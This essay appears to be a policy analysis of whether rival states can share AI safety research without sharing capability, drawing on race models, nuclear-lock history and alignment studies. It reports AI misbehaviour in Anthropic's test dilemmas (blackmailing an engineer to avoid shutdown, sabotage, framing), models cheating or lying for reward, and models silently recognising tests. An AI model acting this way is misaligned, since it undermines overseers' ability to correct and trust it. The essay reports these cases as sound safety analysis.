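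Hinton sounded gloomier still in a Guardian interview on 3 November (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). He warned that AI could cause a major incident by the end of 2027, for example by temporarily knocking out banks or electricity supplies. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quotes him as saying that humanity might have been better off without AI. In the same interview he denied being a "doomer" and said his gut feeling was that people were still in control. By 20 November he was warning of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

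Hinton told The Guardian that he wants an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports that he cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as evidence that suing companies after a release is the wrong approach. New general-purpose models would remain legal if they passed. But the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so an authority that only reviewed models for release would not have prevented that attack.

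Tom's Guide also quotes him telling CNN that it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them. Taken literally, this could mean halting frontier development now, but he had just been talking about things smarter than people, so he may have meant only superintelligence.

His position has changed, though less than the headlines suggest. In July 2025 he saw no chance of stopping AI and placed his hopes in a benevolent superintelligence. Since October 2025 he has wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence until developers can build it safely. He has also become less sure that AI's benefits justify its risks. But his objection from July, that states would not let inspectors into their servers, also applies to this prohibition. He still wants the research he called for in Shanghai. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he urges people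 to spend a lot of money on finding out whether they can create AIs that will always like humans more than they like themselves.

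## Whether safety research can be shared without sharing capability

Under Hinton's plan, countries would share techniques for making AI benign but keep techniques for making it smart to themselves. This is possible only if premise 5 is at least roughly true and the two sets of techniques really are different. The separation doesn't have to be perfect. A government might reasonably share a technique that made a rival's AI slightly more capable and much less dangerous, but it would have good reason to refuse if the technique made the AI much more capable and only slightly less dangerous.

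### What a state would hand over

A state can share several kinds of safety research without handing over a model's weights.

| What the state shares | What it contains | How it might help a rival's capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Steps for producing training text and rewarding behaviour | The same steps may teach other skills |
| Safety test | Tasks and rules for scoring them | It may show how to get the best performance out of a model |
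| Interpretability tool | Software for examining what happens inside a model | Developers who understand their model better may improve it faster |
| Incident report | What a model did wrong and how its developer noticed | It may describe an attack that works |
| Standard | Agreed rules and procedures | Very little |

A foreign laboratory can run a safety test on its own model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around explicit prohibitions, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and none of these tests requires access to an OpenAI model. But more capable models are better at recognising artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. States would therefore have to keep exchanging new tests.

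Interpretability tools are harder to separate from the model they examine. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two trained models. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other rebuilds the list from that description alone. In training, both models receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt list is to the original. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude had recognised a test without saying so.

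Both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under examination, so releasing the version for Claude would mean releasing something very close to Claude. Anthropic instead released the training code, along with finished versions for popular open models. A developer in another country can use the code to build the tool for its own model without learning anything about Claude's weights.

### Four risks in four areas

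*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to sort safety research by what sharing it would give away. It covers four risks of working with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a state would dislike if it wanted those gains for itself. It might help the rival in particular catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. And it might give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

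They then judge how serious each risk would be in four areas of research.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
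| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods are relatively safe to share because they confirm claims about a system without improving it. A method of proving how much compute a training run used gives nobody a better way to train. The partners can also limit the checks to facts that all of them already know. But building checks into chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and inspectors in a data centre may see how its owner protects it. A partner could also build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find such flaws. Being able to share verification research helps supporters of a ban, since rivals could begin by working together on the checks that a treaty would need.

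Protocols are written procedures that specify, for example, when a developer should stop a project, what counts as an AI incident or how to protect model weights. Writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge, so there is little to leak. Negotiating them can still go wrong, because governments and companies have often used international standards to favour their own industries.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier than sharing simple testing software because infrastructure has so many uses. A computing cluster that several countries build for safety experiments can also train more capable models, and a partner could tamper with it.

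Evaluations are difficult to share because testers who want to know how much harm a model could do have to get its best performance out of it, and the methods for doing that can be valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking also draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. Both problems are far smaller when testing whether a model gives false or biased answers.

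None of the ratings is higher than moderate, which favours sharing. But they are researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the paper doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. None of the four areas covers training an AI to have acceptable aims, which is the research Hinton most wants states to share, and this is a more serious gap for his argument. The nearest precedent that Bucknall and colleagues give is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But a lock is a separate part of a bomb, whereas an AI's aims and abilities come from the same weights, and often from the same training.

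### Training with human feedback

The main counterexample to premise 5 is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it to make AI do what people want, and it became one of the methods that turned language models into useful products. It has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
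3. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, developers commonly assume that if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

chance that a person prefers the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first answer scores one point higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made. In the third step, developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because it may otherwise find strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

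A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. It may be able to answer, but only with coaxing from the user. Human feedback trains the model to treat the question as a request, which makes it more obedient and far more useful. Paul Christiano helped invent this method, which Rob Wiblin calls "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible" when introducing Christiano's lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).

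Training a model on human preferences can also reward ability directly. People tend to prefer a correct program to a faulty one and a clear explanation to a muddled one, so a model trained to please them becomes competent as well as polite. Developers can reduce this overlap between safety and capability by asking people to judge only whether an answer is harmful, but anyone who receives the method can apply it to whatever preferences they like.

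The gain in safety is less certain than the gain in usefulness. Christiano now warns that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Had a government given this method to a rival as safety research, the rival's product would have become much better but only partly safer.

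### Whether safer models are simply more capable ones

If safety were just a side effect of capability, states would have no separate safety technique to share. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety tracks capability in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100 percent, and unrelated ones about zero.

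Two popular tests of how well a model satisfies people's preferences had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with capability, compared with an average of 67.5 percent among the capability tests themselves. So the preference tests measured little that an ordinary capability test would have missed, and a developer could have improved its results on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present such gains as progress on safety.

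They also point to methods that made models harder to trick without making them generally more capable, and they found it hard to predict which safety tests would correlate with capability. A state that wants to know whether a technique is safe to share would therefore have to measure its effects.

Evidence from 2024 models is now dated, and later work finds a weaker connection between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only −16 percent across 40 models between capability and results on misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers intended. After adjusting for capability, who developed a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the misalignment ranking, and for more than half in a ranking of how well models resisted attempts to get round their safeguards.

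*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle situations involving human rights, shows the same thing within single companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Two of Google's more capable Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher on capability than a simpler one, but at most 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on questions about dangerous biology.

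These results suggest that some developers improve safety in ways that don't come automatically with capability. They may use a technique that others could learn, or they may just accept more refusals and spend more on safety training. The studies compare finished models, so they can't show how a particular method would affect a rival's model. Testing that requires applying the method to a model and measuring the model's safety and capability before and after.

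### A recipe from Anthropic

Anthropic published an experiment of nearly this kind in May 2026. A year earlier, its researchers had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learned from company emails that an engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior and tried different kinds of further training.

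They traced the problem mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and could use tools such as email. In this unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name.

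The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
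| More of these reasoned answers | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in that training text the AI only advises people and never faces a dilemma or uses a tool. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

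Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AI acting well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Another country could reuse much of this. The paper explains how a model makes the advice: it takes part of the constitution, invents a user with a difficult problem, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the constitution and rewrites it. The rewriting matters most, since without it misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The paper also prints many of the instructions the researchers gave to Claude. A foreign developer would need its own constitution and a model that can write and revise well. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that Chinese developers have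 since overtaken, did much of the writing and revising.

The training itself takes very little compute. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 3 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸, FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. That is less than a millionth of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to initially train the model on 10 trillion tokens, though producing the advice and testing the results take additional resources.

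The recipe reveals nothing about Claude's size or network design and little about how Anthropic makes it good at programming, but it does share some capability. The paper describes a way to produce large amounts of varied, high-quality training text, and a developer could adapt this method to other subjects. Training a model not to blackmail its owner also makes it easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues count this kind of gain as a risk of cooperation, because safety work can make a system more suitable for use.

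Nobody has shown that the recipe works equally well on another company's model. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they warn that other models may respond differently. Some of Claude's good behaviour depends on its recognising itself as Claude, so another developer would need to give its model a similarly firm character. The recipe also does not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

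In a later Anthropic project, Claude did the research. According to the German magazine article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept those that worked. It improved results on tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour without making the trained models generally less capable. That supports premise 5, but only for those ten tests. It would be safer for Anthropic to share the methods than the system that found them, because a similar system could search for ways to make models more capable.

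Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results are compatible with this, since they include one method that carried over to new situations and one that largely didn't. Good results on Claude therefore give a country reason to try a recipe it receives, but not to assume that the recipe will work.

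Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, so developers will increasingly need to examine a model's internal activations. An institute could still share tools for this, but it could not check another country's claims about a model without much closer access to the model.

### Whose idea of benign

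Even a training method that worked on every model would not settle which aims to instil. An American company wrote the constitution that Claude learns from, and the Chinese government would presumably want a different one. McBride and Thierer's objection to treaties, that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means, applies to shared training methods too.

*Thomson* (2026) shows how easily a developer can change a model's outlook. It retrained two existing models to answer differently on topics that countries dispute. On a test graded by five AI judges, the models moved roughly 75 points towards the intended outlook, while their general capability changed by no more than a point. With the best method, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

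This is good evidence that a developer can change what a model says on such topics without changing what it can do. It is also a reason for caution, because the same method can instil other aims. A government could replace Anthropic's constitution with a text about loyalty to the ruling party and follow the same steps.

Supporters of sharing can answer that states only need to agree on a minimum. Hinton worries that AI might take control from people. Governments that disagree about free speech could still agree that an AI should not resist being switched off, copy itself without permission or deceive its operators. They could share methods for instilling those aims and write the rest of their AIs' constitutions separately. *Thomson* suggests that governments can already give models the views they want, so keeping one more method secret would prevent little misuse.

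These replies are fairly convincing for opinions but less so for obedience. An AI that always obeys its government would be benign in the narrow sense that it never takes power for itself, but it could help that government spy on its citizens or attack its neighbours. An army would also much prefer an AI that reliably follows orders. A method that made AI more reliable could therefore be very useful to a rival even if it didn't change the AI's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so Premise 5 may not reassure a defence ministry if it is true only of those scores.

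Different models may apply the same agreed text in different ways. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models to judge whether an AI's answer broke a rule. In one example, the answer encouraged a user to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given the same rule within OpenAI's much longer rulebook. All the models they tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and extra training helped, but asking the model to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Countries that adopted a common standard would therefore also need common examples of how to apply it.

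### Maternal instincts

Hinton hopes that AI will care about people as a mother cares for her baby, which is a more ambitious goal than obedience. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for building "maternal instincts" into AI because he expected much smarter systems to get round any attempt to keep them submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton did not know how to do this technically but thought it critical that researchers work on it.

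Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, told CNN that Hinton's approach was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. A baby has little agency however well its mother treats it, so Li rejects Hinton's goal as well as doubting his method. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, told the same conference that building collaborative relationships between people and AI would be smarter than trying to instil human values in it.

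Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he called the proposal a simplified version of his own, in which an AI can act only to achieve set goals and within built-in guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy and simple rules such as not running people over, but also subservience to humans, which Hinton thinks will fail.

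Researchers also disagree about how much safety work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Christiano thinks nobody can count on any of the available fixes yet.

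There is no agreed method of making AI benign that one country could give to another, but countries could still exchange promising methods and test whether they work elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues want other laboratories to repeat their experiments. The institutes in Hinton's plan could do so by trying a method on their country's smartest model and publishing how its behaviour changed. They would not have to describe the model, though rivals would learn something about its weaknesses from a report that the method had failed.

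## Whether shared safety research makes competition safer

Countries can share some safety methods without revealing much about how to make AI smarter. For Hinton's plan to work, governments must also want to share these methods, and developers must use them to reduce the danger rather than to speed up development.

### Why a state would share

On One Decision, Hinton compared his plan to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to prevent a nuclear war. He expected China, the United States and what he called minor players, such as Britain, France and Canada, to work together to prevent an AI takeover. He expected no such cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict.

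These two groups of problems overlap. An AI trying to take control would probably break into computer networks and deceive people. A government that learned to protect its networks against such an AI would also be better protected against a rival's hackers, and the rival might not want that. Hinton told One Decision that he hoped the people with the most resources would build benevolent AIs powerful enough to control the malicious ones. A government with a weaker AI might fear ending up under a foreign one's control.

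Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons rivals sometimes share technology: a danger that no country can manage alone, a leader's interest in a safer rival, a wish to avoid misunderstandings, and costs too high for one country. Cost explains the International Space Station but hardly applies to a training recipe that costs little to use. The shared danger and the interest in a safer rival fit AI better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that because an AI failure in one place can cause harm anywhere, even competitors gain by collaborating on "certain safety research", wording that lets each government decide what to hold back.

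How much a government holds back depends on how seriously it takes the danger. Suppose two states have equal chances of getting ahead in AI. For each state, getting ahead is worth 10, falling behind is worth -10, and a catastrophe is worth -90. One state has a method that would halve the risk of catastrophe from its rival's project, but sharing it might also help the rival get ahead.

| What the state believes | Largest increase in the rival's chance of getting ahead that it would accept |
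|---|---|
| The risk is 10% | About 24 percentage points |
| The risk is 1% | About 2 percentage points |
| The risk is 10%, and falling behind is as bad as a catastrophe | Under 3 percentage points |

A government can accept Hinton's estimate of the danger and still refuse to share safety research if its fear of falling behind is strong enough. Rendall and colleagues expect that an all-out race would make cooperation on this research much harder and divert time and money from it.

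A state may also hope to benefit from its rival's safety work without doing its own. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that choose how much safety to give up for speed. In one version, neither state knows how capable it is, and they are so hostile that each would consider a win by the other as bad as a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally towards preventing a disaster, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted, because part of the benefit goes to its rival.

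The same temptation could reduce spending on new safety research. It is a weaker reason to keep finished research secret, because a developer that needed a method for its own models has already paid for it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, give the best-known model of how competition affects safety. It has these variables:

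- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

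Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

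If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because differences in skill then matter more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
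|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The third column is higher than the second because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader moves just fast enough that the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety further, so a leader with a tiny advantage takes almost no precautions.

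Later work qualifies the finding that public knowledge makes competition more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead equal to a tenth of the safety scale gives at least a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, openness is safer, because states that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

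In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that secrecy can be dangerous. In their model, two firms can move faster than is safe or keep to a slower pace, and hidden capabilities make the slower pace harder to sustain.

These results concern what rivals know about c, which a team uses to judge how much safety it must give up to win. They do not count against sharing safety research, because a safety method changes how much a developer must give up to be safe, or how much protection it gets, and the developer can use it without learning how capable its rivals are. In practice, publishing a safety method may also reveal what a model can do, for example if an institute reported that the method worked on a model able to do a month of research unaided. The institute could avoid this by publishing the method and the change in behaviour but leaving out the model's abilities.

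### When developers respond by going faster

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. For example, drivers may go a little faster when they wear seat belts, though this usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI developers have an additional reason to take more risks, because developing AI faster may help them beat a rival.

Suppose a shared method halves the risk of catastrophe at any given speed, and developers then go g times as fast. If risk grows in proportion to speed raised to the power b,

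new risk = old risk × ½ × gᵇ

With an old risk of 10 percent, the results are:

| Increase in speed | New risk if b = 1 | New risk if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

When b is 1, sharing reduces the total risk unless developers at least double their speed. When b is 2, a speed increase of about 41 percent cancels the benefit, and a larger increase raises the total risk.

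The race model can show how strongly developers might respond. If two teams with e = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability, and μ is 1.5, they choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If both then get a method that halves the chance of disaster at every safety level, skipping precautions gains as much speed as before but adds only half as much danger. Both teams therefore abandon their precautions completely, and the risk rises to 50 percent. If μ is only 0.4, the same teams start with hardly any precautions and a risk of 80 percent. With the new method they abandon those too, but the risk still falls to 50 percent because they had so few to drop.

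A method that lets teams take precautions with less delay has a better effect. If the same safety level slows a team half as much, the result is the same as doubling μ. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, each then chooses complete safety, and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero. Teams have less reason to cut corners because doing so no longer saves much time. Countries would therefore do well to share methods that save developers time or compute, such as Anthropic's short training on ethical advice, as well as those that limit the damage from careless work.

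The political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues have studied this trade-off in more detail. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one of their models, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The breakthrough is sure to help if companies are so reckless that going faster is impractical. More cautious companies still have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is certain to make them safer. A breakthrough can even increase the total risk, as in the example with μ = 1.5, but only if it works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

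In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper about races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safety improvements benefit bitter rivals more reliably than friendlier ones. Friendlier rivals were holding back, and a small improvement may tempt them to deploy riskier AI. This is a problem for Hinton's plan, because sharing is most likely to reduce the danger between the states least willing to share.

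Sharing that also helped the weaker side catch up could make competition safer or more dangerous. In the draft's model, a laggard that is close behind and very hostile cuts corners to win, so catching up reduces the danger. Catching up increases the danger if the laggard is far behind or only moderately hostile, because such a laggard would otherwise hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants. Those who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move.

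Nobody has measured how much AI developers speed up when their safety methods improve. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training with human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible, though the companies might have released those models anyway. More encouragingly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model the slower pace is easier to sustain when safety advances quickly, probably because a firm then gives up less by waiting until its next system is safe. Whether better safety methods lead developers to wait or to rush may therefore depend on how soon the next improvement will come.

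### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States had a strong reason to care about the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons, since an unauthorised launch by either side could have destroyed both. It had accepted a similar risk with its own weapons. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although, as Stafford and colleagues recount, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war.

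Permissive action links reduce this danger by preventing a weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the devices in a public speech. Sharing it did not require a treaty or a joint laboratory.

The United States was later less willing to share this technology. In the early 1990s China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal. It supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but not the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

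In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology and argues that the technology's complexity affected them, as did relations between the governments. A country can explain a simple device in general terms and let its rival build one. Later safety systems were more closely integrated with the warhead, so helping another country with them meant having specialists work together and pass on practical knowledge. That exposes more secrets and requires trust between the scientists. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such trust in the 1990s, but American and Chinese laboratories built less of it.

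By this reasoning, published training recipes and safety-testing software are the easiest AI safety research to share, because a foreign laboratory can use them without help. Work that requires experts from both countries to examine a frontier model together is more like the later nuclear systems. States would find it harder to begin such work during a crisis than to continue work their scientists had already started.

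Safety training is much harder to separate from a model's abilities than an early lock was from a bomb, and the comparison fails in two other ways. Engineers could test a lock by trying to set off the mechanism without the code, but no comparable test can show that a system much cleverer than its testers will never try to take control. The system might behave well only until it had a chance to succeed. An AI that reliably follows orders is also more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't help a bomb destroy its target.

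The locks also did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had a few thousand nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 in 1986. This was tolerable because each warhead could have a lock that engineers already knew how to make. Hinton's plan would let AI become more powerful while researchers were still looking for an equivalent for AI.

### Whether a method would come in time

Sharing a safety method does not change any developer's reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI, from when it can automate programming for AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The starting assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the effects of different policies but do not predict the actual danger.

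| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race and spend 5% of their compute on safety research | 75% |
| Companies race but must spend 25% of their compute on safety research | 53.6% |
| All companies follow a common limit on capability research | 4.1% |

With the common limit, development takes 69 months instead of 18, which gives safety research far more time. The difference between the last two rows depends partly on the assumption that extra compute helps safety research only modestly, with five times the compute making companies learn roughly 1.6 times as fast.

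Sharing could help more if the three companies exchanged all their safety findings immediately and never duplicated each other's work. Each might then learn three times as fast, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75 to about 11 percent, provided that nobody sped up in response. Real companies would duplicate some work, and some methods would suit only one company's models, so the benefit would be smaller.

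Gan also finds that sharing capability research would slow companies down. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Each would also face all the added danger from its own discoveries. Hinton's plan keeps this research secret, which preserves the incentive to race. But publishing it would help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse AI, and companies are unlikely to publish everything immediately.

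A leading country could instead share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain, which is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency because the agency helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. The bargain can last without outside enforcement if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. It would be hard to arrange between the United States and China, because neither is likely to agree to be the one that forgoes the technology.

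If nothing restrains AI development, the value of sharing safety research depends on timing. Suppose one country working alone would need six years to find a reliable way of making AI benign, and two countries sharing everything would need three. Sharing would prevent a catastrophe only if AI capable of taking over arrived between three and six years from now. If it arrived sooner, even countries that shared would not have a method yet, and if it arrived later, a country working alone would already have one. Slowing capability research would also help, by delaying the arrival of dangerous AI.

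Developers would also have to adopt the method once it existed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general human abilities, and several of the people behind them dismissed concerns about safety. Such developers may not use a shared method, especially if it would slow them down. A single reckless project matters a great deal if it is at the frontier, but less if it is far behind, because others would have time to stop it or prepare.

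## What states have shared so far

An international community of AI safety institutes had already existed for eight months when Hinton, speaking in Shanghai, called for one. Its members work on how to test AI, not how to train it to be benign, and China is not a member. The other arrangements differ in which countries take part and what they share.

| Arrangement | What participants exchange | United States | China |
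|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes, since 2024 | Tests and testing methods | Yes | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Research priorities | Individual researchers | Individual researchers |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Warnings and demands | Individual experts | Individual experts |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, since 2025 | Commitments and practices | No | Yes |
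| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Summaries of published findings | Experts only | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promises of outside testing and incident alerts | Companies only | No |
| US–China channel, agreed in September 2026 | Incident alerts | Yes | Yes |

### Testing AI together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in 2024 with institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a new focus on the science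 of measuring AI. The United Kingdom coordinates the network.

The network has published three joint tests. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. The United States is not on the list of participants for either test.

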